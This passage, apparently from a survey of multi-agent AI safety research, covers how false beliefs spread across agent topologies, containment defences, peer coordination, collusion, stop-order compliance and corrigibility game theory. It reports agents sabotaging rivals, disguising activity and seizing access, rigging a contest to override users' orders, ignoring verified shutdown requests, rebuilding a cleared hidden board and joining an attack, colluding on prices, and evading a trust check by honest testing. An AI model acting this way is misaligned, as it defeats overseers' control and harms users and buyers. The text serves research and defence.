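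Now suppose that one of six agents is certain of the false claim and never changes its mind, while the other five start at 0:

- **Star, stubborn hub:** the workers hear only the hub, so each ends at 2/3, or 0.67.
- **Fully connected:** each peer gives a fifth of its attention to the stubborn agent and the rest to the other four, who end up with the same belief b. Solving b = (2/3)(1/5 + 4b/5) gives 0.29.
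- **Star, stubborn worker:** the hub divides its attention among five workers and ends at 0.21, and the other four workers end at 0.14.
- **One-way chain, stubborn first agent:** the belief weakens by a third at each step, from 0.67 for the second agent to 0.13 for the sixth.

The first three cases illustrate a general result. Abedini and colleagues prove that a stubborn agent has the most influence on the group's average belief as the hub of a star, less as a peer in a fully connected group, and the least as a worker in a star. This holds for any group of three or more in which the other agents have the same susceptibility ψ, between 0 and 1, and give the stubborn peer or worker the same share of attention. If agents divide their attention equally, a stubborn peer's influence shrinks towards zero as the group grows, but a stubborn hub's does not, because each worker still listens only to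 the hub.

If the other agents have no attachment to their initial beliefs (γ = 0), one agent that never changes its own belief eventually convinces every agent connected to it. The topology affects only how long this takes.

In the opinion model, a corrupt hub is worse than a corrupt peer in a fully connected group. The infection model gives the opposite result because every link carries the full risk, so the risk grows with the number of links. The opinion model instead gives each agent a fixed amount of attention. A worker gives all of it to the hub, while a peer divides it among many others.

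The equations are the same whether the belief is true or false, so an overseer who could hold the hub to a corrected belief would have the same advantage as an attacker at the hub. The hub's influence therefore makes a star easier to steer as well as more vulnerable. This steering is weaker than control in Kalman's sense, because the hub pulls all the workers in the same direction.

### How well the opinion model fits

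Abedini and colleagues tested the model on groups built from six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds and reported the probability they gave each answer. One agent defended a wrong answer throughout. The researchers fitted the equation to the reported beliefs afterwards, and the agents didn't use it themselves.

The fitted model explained between 85 and 98 per cent of the variation in beliefs, depending on the language model and the questions. When the researchers fitted it only to data up to round 7, it explained 77 to 97 per cent of the variation in rounds 8 to 10. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because beliefs usually settle in fewer than ten rounds.

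To compare topologies, the researchers took questions that the non-attacking agents all ended up answering correctly when no attacker was present, and measured how often an agent that began with the right answer finished with a wrong one. In groups of six, the average rate was 0.65 with the attacker at the hub of a star, 0.33 in a fully connected group and 0.24 with the attacker as a worker in a star. These are failures of task performance, and would become safety failures if someone acted on the answers. The tests didn't measure how well the groups took up a correction.

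If each of the star's six agents is equally likely to be the corrupt one, the average rate is (0.65 + 5 × 0.24)/6 = 0.31, about the same as in the fully connected group. The star does worse only if the hub is the corrupt agent more than about 22 per cent of the time. That may well happen in practice, since the orchestrator at the hub reads every worker's output and an attacker has the most to gain by corrupting that agent.

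### Biased decisions in five topologies

*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) tested how a planted bias spreads through groups of five agents. The groups predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000, would reoffend, or would return to hospital. The researchers replaced the responses of one or more agents with a fixed answer based on gender alone and justified with a stereotype. In any later rounds, those agents answered normally. The researchers compared the other agents' decisions with those made in the same group without the replacement.

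The experiments connected the agents in five ways: a star, a chain, a fully connected group, a mesh in which each agent reads three others, and a cycle in which the last agent of a chain reports back to the first. The table shows how often decisions changed with Qwen3-8B, the model that followed the injected bias most clearly.

| Topology | Where the bias entered | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
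| Fully connected | Four of five agents | 12% on average |
| Mesh | Four of five agents | 10% on average |
| Star | Centre | 27% of the outer agents' decisions, 22% of the centre's final ones |
| Star | One to three outer agents | Almost none of the centre's final decisions |
| Star | All four outer agents | 13.5% of the centre's final decisions |
| Chain | First agent | 25% of the second agent's decisions |
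| Chain | Second agent | 32% of the third agent's decisions |

The fully connected group and the mesh changed little when the bias entered through one to three agents. The chain and the cycle were the most sensitive. Another measure was the gap between men and women in how often the group correctly identified positive cases, such as people who did earn more than $50,000. With Qwen3-8B, the bias widened this gap by up to 0.70 in the chain and 0.61 in the cycle, on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest increase in the fully connected group was 0.25, with four of the five agents affected.

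Decisions didn't always change in the direction of the bias. In the chain and the cycle, Gemma-4-26B often changed its decisions in the opposite direction. Gemma-4-12B changed up to 20 per cent of the chain's final decisions with little effect on the gap between men and women, so an audit of the gap alone would have missed the disruption. In a control test with Qwen3-8B, injected responses unrelated to gender often changed even more decisions, but not consistently towards the bias.

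The topologies also differed in how their agents reached decisions. In the fully connected group and the mesh, every agent made an independent decision before reading the others, revised it twice, and then took part in a majority vote. In the chain, every agent after the first read its predecessor's decision before making its own, and the last agent decided alone. Some of the dense groups' resistance may therefore come from independent first judgements and voting. A result from the cycle also suggests this. When the bias entered through the fifth agent, the first agent changed only 14 per cent of its final decisions, possibly because it could look back at its own earlier decision.

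The star also differed from a typical orchestrator with workers, because its outer agents answered the same question as the centre after reading the centre's response. An orchestrator that assigned separate tasks might spread less bias because it wouldn't tell workers what to conclude, but it might spread more if it built the bias into their task descriptions.

### Containment by cutting links

If the hub of a star is corrupt, cutting its outgoing links (nine in a group of ten) stops all further spread. If an unidentified worker is corrupt, the same cut protects the other workers, although the hub may still accept the false claim. In a chain, cutting one link protects every agent beyond it.

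In a fully connected group of 10 agents, the claim can spread along many paths. To separate k corrupt agents from the rest, someone has to find all of the corrupt ones and cut k(10 − k) links, which is 9 for one corrupt agent, 21 for three and 25 for five. If nobody knows which agents are corrupt, the only certain way to stop the spread is to cut all 45 links.

However, cutting off the hub also stops it from assigning work, which nearly halts the whole group. A group of ten peers can cut off one suspect and continue with the other nine. A false alarm about the hub therefore disrupts more work than a false alarm about a peer.

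Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of defence in *BlindGuard*. Their system learns what normal exchanges look like, compares each agent's responses with those of its neighbours and the whole group, and blocks messages from the agents that differ most. The tests used GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model, with three compromised agents in each group. The table averages the published results of six tests. The detection score is the probability that the system rates a compromised agent more suspicious than a normal one.

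| Topology | Attack success without defence | With BlindGuard | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 31.2% | 14.1% | 79.5% |
| Tree | 26.6% | 13.4% | 75.6% |
| Star | 33.1% | 13.5% | 83.6% |
| Random links | 31.0% | 16.0% | 79.0% |

The star was the most vulnerable without a defence and gained the most from one, with a 59 per cent reduction compared with 48 per cent for random links. This fits the idea that corruption is easier to contain in a star, but the compromised agents were also easiest to detect there, which could explain the difference. Miao and colleagues didn't test a fully connected group, so the results don't show how well cutting links works where there are the most paths between agents.

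The system also had an unrealistic advantage, because it always blocked three agents and exactly three were compromised. When it used a fixed threshold of suspicion instead, attack success on one set of questions rose from 22 to 27 per cent in the star network and stayed at about 30 per cent in the network with random links. The defence did work in larger groups, where after three rounds it cut attack success from 29.5 to 5.6 per cent with 20 agents and from 20.9 to 3.8 per cent with 50.

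A group can reduce a corrupt agent's influence without cutting it off. In one of Abedini and colleagues' defences, the system's owner tested the agents on ten questions with known answers, then told each agent how much to trust the others. With GPT-5 mini, this cut the attack success rate from 0.19 to 0.02. But when the corrupt agent answered the test questions honestly and misled the others only afterwards, the rate rose to 0.83, far higher than with no defence, because the group now trusted it. Checking a random fifth of later questions lowered the rate to 0.35. This defence gives a group of peers a central authority that decides whom they should trust, and it works only for tasks where the owner can obtain some correct answers.

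Blocking messages or reducing trust doesn't remove a false belief that other agents have already taken in. If the battery maker's agents have saved the claim about the lost customer in a shared file, they can pick it up again after the agent that introduced it is gone. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, warn that shared memory makes a group much harder to return to a sound state than a single agent. They suggest that dividing memory between agents, so that each can read and change only what it needs, may be more durable than filtering messages. Dividing memory limits the damage in either arrangement, but it would hinder peers that coordinate through a shared board more than it would hinder an orchestrator's workers, who can each work from a separate task description.

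## How peers behave when no agent is in charge

A group of peers can also go wrong when nobody has corrupted its members. In August 2026 Anthropic published a series of experiments in which Claude agents shared a forum, a server or a market and had to organise themselves. Most results concern task performance and some concern harm, but none of the experiments measured how easily a person could have corrected the group.

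### Building a game without a manager

Peers do well when they hardly depend on each other. In the search for security flaws described earlier, the 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or 9.9 flaws per million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or 3.2 per million. But about half of the peers' finds lay outside the directories that the independent agents had to search, and within those directories the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. Much of the peers' lead therefore came from their freedom to choose where to look.

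Groups of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours to build a fantasy game, which required them to fit their work together. Anthropic tried three prompts. The baseline told the agents to form teams and cooperate. The second prescribed the teams, such as programming, artistic direction and play-testing. The third was the "CEO hierarchy" described earlier, with one agent as chief executive. All three prompts led to bad games, with baffling interfaces and a pace that no human could follow.

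The choice of model mattered much more. To alter the shared code, an agent proposes a change, which takes effect when someone merges it into the main version. Groups of 80 agents proposed 876 changes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6 but merged few of them, because the proposals often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Groups using Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while also working on each other's files.

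This is weak evidence about enforced central control, because the chief executive had a title but no extra powers. The published merging figures average the three prompts, so they can't show whether the hierarchy improved coordination. There are also no figures on how often the other agents followed the chief's assignments. Every game was bad, so game quality could not reveal a modest benefit either. A test of enforced control would let only the chief merge changes, start other agents and stop them.

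*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) came slightly closer to such a test by varying whether workers could read the user's request. One agent divided a market research report among three workers, and a language model scored how much work they duplicated. The average score was 3.2 when only the dividing agent saw the request and 4.3 when the workers saw it too. Most of the difference came from a request that needed only two workers, and there were only nine runs of each version. Keeping the request from the workers may have helped them stick to their assigned parts, but it can also hide a harmful task's purpose from them.

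### Incompatible orders on one server

In the conflict test mentioned earlier, the three agents were copies of one model, and at the start none knew about the others. Each worked from its own machine and had to convert the same Python program, which ran on a fourth machine, into a different language. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, disguised their own activity and tried to take away each other's access. Some episodes ended when one agent locked the others out, and some when all but one gave up. Others ended in a truce that all three accepted, and the rest never settled.

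Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its episodes, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. The truce rate does not fully measure safety, because it records only how an episode ended, not the damage done before it. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, and the agents negotiated only after undoing that victory.

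The kind of truce also matters for controllability. In many episodes the agents cleaned up, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in, which returned the decision to an overseer. In several episodes with Mythos 5, they instead held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. The agent assigned Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour it. The losers then conceded and abandoned their own users' instructions, so the agents had decided for themselves whose order to carry out.

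An orchestrator could have noticed the contradiction before any work began, but only if it received all three orders. Anthropic didn't test this arrangement.

### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of a language model often behave like the identical followers in the linear model. In an early version of the game test, 30 copies started work at once, and 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. In a writing workshop, several agents gave their first story the same title, although nobody had suggested a subject. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does, all the agents settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time.

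*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes this kind of sameness from conformity through social influence, in which agents change their minds because of what others say. Cutting the links between agents can reduce social influence, but it doesn't make copies of one model choose differently from one another.

Agents that make the same choice can overload a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

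In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, five agents share 20 units of computing power. If their requests add up to more than 20, each agent receives its request multiplied by (20/total)². When all five ask for 4 units, each gets 4. If one asks for 8 while the others still ask for 4, the total is 24, so that agent gets 8 × (20/24)² ≈ 5.6 units and the others get about 2.8 each. If all five ask for 8, each gets only 2. The price of anarchy measures this kind of loss, and copies are prone to it because they are likely to give in to the temptation to ask for more together.

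Telling the agents to put the system's limit ahead of their own results reduced the overload but didn't end it. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on common rules, though the forum's success would depend on the agents' prompts and willingness to cooperate. A limit that the queue enforces, such as one request per agent per minute, doesn't depend on either.

Copies also provide less redundancy than their number suggests, because their errors are correlated. Suppose each agent gives an estimate whose error has variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The average of N estimates then has an error variance of

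σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.

With independent errors, the variance would be σ²/N. The group is therefore worth

N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. If ρ is 0, ten agents count as ten. If ρ is 0.7, they count as 10/7.3 = 1.4, and no number of further copies can raise the figure above 1/0.7 = 1.43.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.70 among ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The copies bet on which of two answers to a question was right, and the market price combined their bets. The market favoured the right answer 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single agent. With 40 agents, the market's figure was 69.6 per cent.

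Mixing models helps somewhat. Across four model families, the correlation was 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models, so ten agents are worth about 2.2 independent agents when the models differ, up from 1.4 when they are the same. The questions tested common misconceptions, which may have increased the correlations, and larger models may behave differently. But using models from several companies doesn't guarantee independence. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

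Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree more than chance would predict depends on the baseline. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of questions. If some questions are hard for every model, the expected agreement is even higher. Frequent agreement therefore does not by itself show that two models share a flaw.

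Adding agents also can't make up for a poor source that they all read. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows that the errors a group's members share limit how much information the group can extract. Giving copies of an agent different tasks doesn't make their judgement independent either.

### Why sellers match prices

Similarity between agents can also weaken competition. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game where each bought at the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Reid and colleagues call the first kind of collusion explicit and the second tacit.

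The pricing experiment by Huang and colleagues has simple rules that show why matching can pay. Each unit costs the seller 10, the cheapest seller makes the only sale in a round, and sellers with the same lowest price share the profit. Suppose there are three sellers and two of them charge 15. The third has these options:

| Third seller's price | Its profit in this round |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0 |
| 15 | (15 − 10)/3 = 1.67 |
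| 14 | 14 − 10 = 4 |

Undercutting earns the third seller the most in this round, but its rivals will see the lower price and can respond. If they charge 10 from then on, the third seller earns 4 once and nothing afterwards. If it matches them at 15, it earns 5 over three rounds and 16.7 over ten. Matching is therefore the better choice if the seller expects at least two more rounds after this one and believes that its rivals would retaliate. A public price board shows the rivals all they need to retaliate, so closing the private channel doesn't remove the threat.

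More sellers should make collusion harder. Let δ be the value a seller places on a profit in the next round, relative to the same profit now. If n sellers share a profit of π in every round, matching each other's price forever is worth π/(n(1 − δ)) to each of them. A seller who undercuts the others by a penny earns almost π, but only once. Matching is better if δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.88 for eight. With more sellers, each gets a smaller share of the collusive profit, so each has to be more patient to pass up the chance to take all of it once.

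*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Prices ended up 22 per cent above the competitive level with two patient sellers, 36 per cent with three, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. The rise from two to three sellers doesn't fit the simple formula, but the drop after that does.

Differences between the sellers also weakened collusion. With two sellers, the price increase fell from 22 to 10 per cent when one optimised only for immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one had less access to price data. It was 2 to 8 per cent when one seller used an older kind of learning algorithm. But prices were still 21 per cent too high when the sellers were a large and a small version of the same model, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

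Huang and colleagues found collusion less often. Their three sellers could message each other over ten rounds, and the researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose steadily or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none of five when the prompt recommended long-term thinking, and in three of five when it also gave the agents a patient personality. Five runs per prompt are too few to show that the prompts mattered. Even a gap as large as the one between none and three of five would arise by chance about one time in six.

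Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. Huang and colleagues say that such warnings are often not enough, but none of their three pricing prompts included one. Evidence from real markets predates language models. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in markets with two or three sellers after the stations adopted pricing algorithms.

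Collusion harms buyers even though each agent is doing what its principal asked. Putting one agent in charge of all the sellers wouldn't solve the problem, because that agent could set the high price directly. A marketplace operator with a reason to protect buyers is in a better position to act, for instance by limiting what sellers can see of each other's past prices.

### Private facts and false reports

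Peers with a common goal can still fail to share what they know. Psychologists test this in people with a "hidden profile", a task in which the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong choice. Suppose four agents must choose between two suppliers. All four know the same three points in favour of supplier A, and each also knows a different point in favour of supplier B. Each agent therefore prefers A, by three points to one. If they pooled what they know, B would win by four to three. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) builds its tasks on the same principle, so that the right answer no longer follows if any one private fact is removed.

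Facts that every agent already has are more likely to come up in discussion. If each of four agents mentions each fact it knows with probability 0.5, a shared fact comes up with probability 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94 and a private one with probability 0.5. All four private facts come up only 6 per cent of the time. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) describes the same bias in human groups, whose members also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

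Anthropic gave groups of four agents choices of this kind about hiring, investment and property. In 400 episodes per model, the agents discussed the case and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85 per cent of the time. Groups based on the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin, because the shared facts favoured the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every case.

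The single agent's performance shows what a well-informed orchestrator could achieve. The experiment did not include an orchestrator, and a real one would match that performance only if its workers reported every private fact and it recognised which ones mattered.

A coordinator that trusts every report has the opposite weakness. In another test, Anthropic had an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent received no warning, but it could have found the liar by comparing the scouts' overlapping reports. At higher rates of lying, the share of correct route decisions stayed near 0.85 with Mythos 5 but fell to 0.62 with the Sonnet models.

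Making agents more sceptical would help with the lying scout but make the hidden-profile problem worse, because the crucial fact there comes from one agent and no other agent can confirm it. Making them more trusting would have the reverse effect. An agent needs a way to judge each source, such as a record of its past accuracy.

### Majorities, mediators and authorities

Huang and colleagues tested 15 such risks in arrangements that ranged from peers in a market to chains and groups with a central agent. The table shows how often some of these risks appeared.

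| Problem | Arrangement | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers raise prices or keep them high | Peers | 4 of 15 runs |
| No agent takes an unattractive but necessary task | Peers | 9 of 18 runs |
| An agent misreports information to benefit itself | Chain with one relay | 8 of 8 runs |
| Agents act on an ambiguous request without asking | One agent directs the others | 12 of 12 runs |
| Agents stick to an outdated order | Chain | 4 of 12 runs throughout, 7 for part of the time |
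| Agents sneak a secret number past a monitor | Chain with a monitor | 0 of 10 runs |

The frequencies don't show which arrangement is safer, because each test used a different task and some used old models such as GPT-4o. But they show that putting one agent in charge creates its own problems. GPT-4o asked for clarification whenever it handled an ambiguous request alone. When it had to divide the work among other agents, it guessed, for example by picking one of the many towns called Springfield. Guessing reduces the user's control, because they lose the chance to correct a misunderstanding before the work begins.

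An agent at the centre may also give in to the majority. In one test, a moderator heard from ten agents, split seven to three, and then chose between two remedies for an overheating phone. When the majority disagreed with the moderator's initial preference, the moderator switched to the other remedy in seven of eight runs. In four of those seven, its initial preference was the right answer.

A second test is less convincing. A summarising agent accepted a false news story in six of ten runs, and Huang and colleagues suggest that it followed the majority. But in four of those runs, more agents had called the story fake than true. The story's apparent popularity, or the reputation of the outlets that carried it, might explain the result better.

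A mediator seemed to help peers agree. Three agents with conflicting cultural customs had ten rounds to plan a festival, while a fourth summarised their positions and scored their agreement from 0 to 10. When the fourth agent only summarised and scored, one of three runs reached the target score of 8. When it also proposed compromises, all three runs did, although it had no power to impose them. However, it was scoring agreement on its own proposals, and each setup had only three runs.

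Agents did worse when they deferred to an authority. Five agents in a chain prepared a treatment plan for a patient. The second recommended the correct plan from medical guidelines, and the third, a biased senior doctor, recommended a wrong one. When the prompts didn't mention the doctor's standing, the final plan was correct in all ten runs. When the last two agents' prompts described the doctor as highly experienced, the final plan was wrong in all ten, even though those prompts also included a warning that authorities can be mistaken.

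A few words about status can therefore strongly affect which of two recommendations agents choose, even though the title of chief executive made little difference to the groups building a game. The doctor in this test was always wrong, so the result shows how strongly the agents deferred, but deferring would have helped the patient if the doctor had been right.

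## Whether a group can be corrected or shut down

Even agents that defer so readily to a senior doctor may not stop as a group when their overseer tells them to. The order also has to reach every agent and end the programs and tasks that the agents have already started, so a group can keep going even if all its members are willing to stop.

### Following a stop order

Suppose the battery maker's manager learns that the agents are using a stolen document and orders them to stop. Under centralised control, the order goes to the orchestrator. If the orchestrator can't read new messages while its workers are busy, the order has to wait. After reading the order, the orchestrator has to stop assigning work and cancel the four tasks under way. Each worker then has to stop its task, any program it has started and any work it has passed to another agent.

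Cancelling a task also requires deciding what happens to the tasks that depend on it. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes a system in which an orchestrator can kill a worker's process and mark its subtask as cancelled. Tasks that depend on that subtask then go ahead with a placeholder instead of the missing result, unless the orchestrator removes the dependency.

Under distributed control, the manager posts the order to stop on the shared board, and each of the five peers stops when it next reads the board. No single agent can block the order, but it doesn't reach a peer that no longer checks the board, or a helper that a peer started without the manager's knowledge. The manager also has to check all five peers to be sure the work has ended.

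Work can also restart after a successful stop. An orchestrator may treat a cancelled task as a failed one and reassign it, or a peer may pick up the unfinished work from a shared task board. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that runs agents, lists a similar fault, in which the software treats a stop command as a failure if the command arrives while the software is waiting to retry. In the system that *Prime Agent* (2026) describes, agents keep running when the user disconnects, and messages to an inactive agent wait until it becomes active again. A restarted agent could therefore receive an old instruction to continue.

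The OpenAI agents that rebuilt their hidden message board show that stopping a group may not have a lasting effect. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the experiments and cleared the board, but newly started agents had a new one within two days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and about 700 of them then joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Anderson has so far found no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

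*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty laws and other instruments for governing AI. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully covers how to coordinate a stop or when work may resume.

### Actions that outlast the order

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks for building agents, with scripted steps in place of a language model. In all six, at least one kind of action could still take effect after the framework reported the run as cancelled. For example, a worker's email could go out after the manager saw confirmation that the work had stopped. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) accordingly advises against reporting a cancellation as complete until it is confirmed.

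Pausing work for a person's approval has a similar weakness. Five of the frameworks let a person approve an action before it runs, and in all five the pause held back only that action, while others in the same step went ahead. In 1,000 random workflows on one framework, all 577 actions due in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause, and none of the 694 due later did. With real language models in control, actions took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs on tasks written to make this possible. This was much rarer on more natural tasks, where the models usually made one change at a time.

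Stopping the agent that made a mistake may also come too late. Zhan and colleagues ran groups of seven scripted agents, had one agent produce a faulty result, and raised an alarm shortly afterwards. They compared two ways of cancelling work in A2A, Google's protocol for passing tasks between agents, with their own system, Airlock. The last column shows the median share of sound work that survived, out of the work the stop put at risk.

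| Response to the alarm | Runs with no further harmful action | Sound work kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| Cancel every agent | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Airlock: pause every affected agent | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock: block only selected steps | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its result. Airlock did better because it records which agents have read what, so it can trace the error forward. However, it relies on one central controller to read all the records, and in a test with 63 agents this controller fell between 27 and 91 seconds behind. Only 1 of the 22 runs had no further harmful action. These tests measured whether software can enforce a stop, not whether agents would obey an instruction to stop.

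### How often agents obey

No experiment published in 2026 seems to have tested how many language-model agents in a working group stop when ordered to. The closest work on groups is *Robust Instruction Compliance in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that learn by trial and error and receive instructions that interrupt their work. It finds that these interruptions can make the agents' estimates of the value of their actions inconsistent, and it proposes a correction.

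There is better evidence for single agents. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of agents at work and tested how seven models responded. In the main tests, the agent could verify by digital signature that the request came from its operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on a set of software repairs, 1.4 per cent in real developers' sessions and 3.6 per cent on command-line tasks. Some continued even after verifying the signature, and their responses gave finishing the work as the reason.

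The researchers also ran tests without the signature check and tests in which they hid a false stop request in a file or query result that the agent read. The table shows the results for command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
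| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a signature, the models that obeyed real requests most reliably also tended to obey false ones. The same problem could arise in a group, where a worker usually receives its orders as text from the orchestrator and a peer reads them on a board where any agent can post. If the overseer signed the order and the orchestrator passed it on unchanged, each worker could check the signature.

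The way an order arrives also affects whether an agent notices it. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, sent stop orders to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini during a task, and neither stopped in any of 40 trials. The models never mentioned the order when it appeared in the output of a command, and when it appeared in the conversation they always mentioned it but carried on. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80 per cent of the time. All three models are old, but using software to end the run as soon as the order appears doesn't depend on the model, and this succeeded in all 120 trials.

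Thorstad (2026) warns in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* against treating such failures as evidence of a general tendency to resist shutdown. In one test, three leading models stopped resisting entirely once researchers told them how to shut themselves down.

### The off-switch game for one agent

In theory, an agent can have a reason of its own to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed this in 2017 with the off-switch game, in which an agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve the action or switch the agent off. The agent and the person share a payoff, but the agent doesn't know what it will be.

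Suppose the agent thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always makes the right choice, waiting for the person to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The agent therefore prefers to wait. In this game, an agent is corrigible, or disposed to accept correction, if waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching itself off.

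If the person is right with probability r, waiting is worth 6r − 4(1 − r) = 10r − 4. This is at least 2 only if r is 0.6 or more, so the agent defers only to a person whose judgement is at least as reliable as its own. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* points out that the result also depends on feedback not reducing the payoff and on the game having a single round. In the example, the agent does not defer even to an infallible person if asking reduces the payoff by more than 4.

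Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, give a general threshold. They assume that the agent's belief about the payoff follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the person makes more mistakes when the stakes are small. A parameter β measures how error-prone the person is. The agent is corrigible exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

With σ and β both at 1, an agent that expects a payoff of 0.48 waits, and one that expects 0.55 acts.

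### Two agents that can ask a person

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the game to two agents. Each can take one of two actions or leave the choice to a person, who picks the best available outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The game counts as corrigible if the only equilibrium is for both agents to leave the choice to the person.

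In one example, two factory robots do best if they handle different materials, but they don't know which robot should take which. They share a payoff between 1 and 4. If they think the two assignments are equally likely to be right, the payoffs imply that each robot prefers to ask, whatever the other does, once p is above 2/3. If they are 90 per cent sure of one assignment, both asking is an equilibrium only if p is at least about 0.95. As with a single agent, the robots defer only if they doubt which action is right and trust the person.

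When the agents may have conflicting interests, the best action for one depends on what the other does. An agent with certain beliefs even becomes more inclined to ask the person as the person becomes less reliable. Dable-Heath and colleagues still found conditions under which both agents ask.

In one model, an agent defends a computer network against an adversary, and only the defender can ask a person for help. If the person is always right, any doubt about which action is better gives the defender a reason to ask. If the person chooses at random, asking is never better than the defender's best action, and if the person always picks the worse action, the defender never asks.

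### Corrigible alone but not together

The two robots hold the same beliefs, whereas Agrawal and colleagues allow agents to disagree about the payoffs. They show that agents that would each defer alone may not defer as a group. Their agents choose at the same time, can't communicate, and answer to one person. An agent is individually corrigible if it is corrigible when all the others are off. A group is corrigible if it is an equilibrium for all agents to wait and, in every equilibrium, each agent finds waiting at least as good as its alternatives. They count only equilibria in which no agent chooses at random.

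In the simplest example, from an earlier version of the paper, two countries have AI systems that can respond to a threat to undersea cables. The first number in each cell is system 1's payoff and the second is system 2's.

| | System 2 acts | System 2 waits | System 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| System 1 waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| System 1 switches off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

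If system 2 is off, system 1 gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so system 1 is individually corrigible, and the same is true of system 2. There is an equilibrium in which both systems wait. But if system 2 acts, system 1 gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting, so there is also an equilibrium in which both act, and the group is not corrigible. If system 1 expects system 2 to act with probability q and otherwise wait, acting is worth 4 − q and waiting is worth 6 − 4q, so system 1 waits only if q is at most 2/3.

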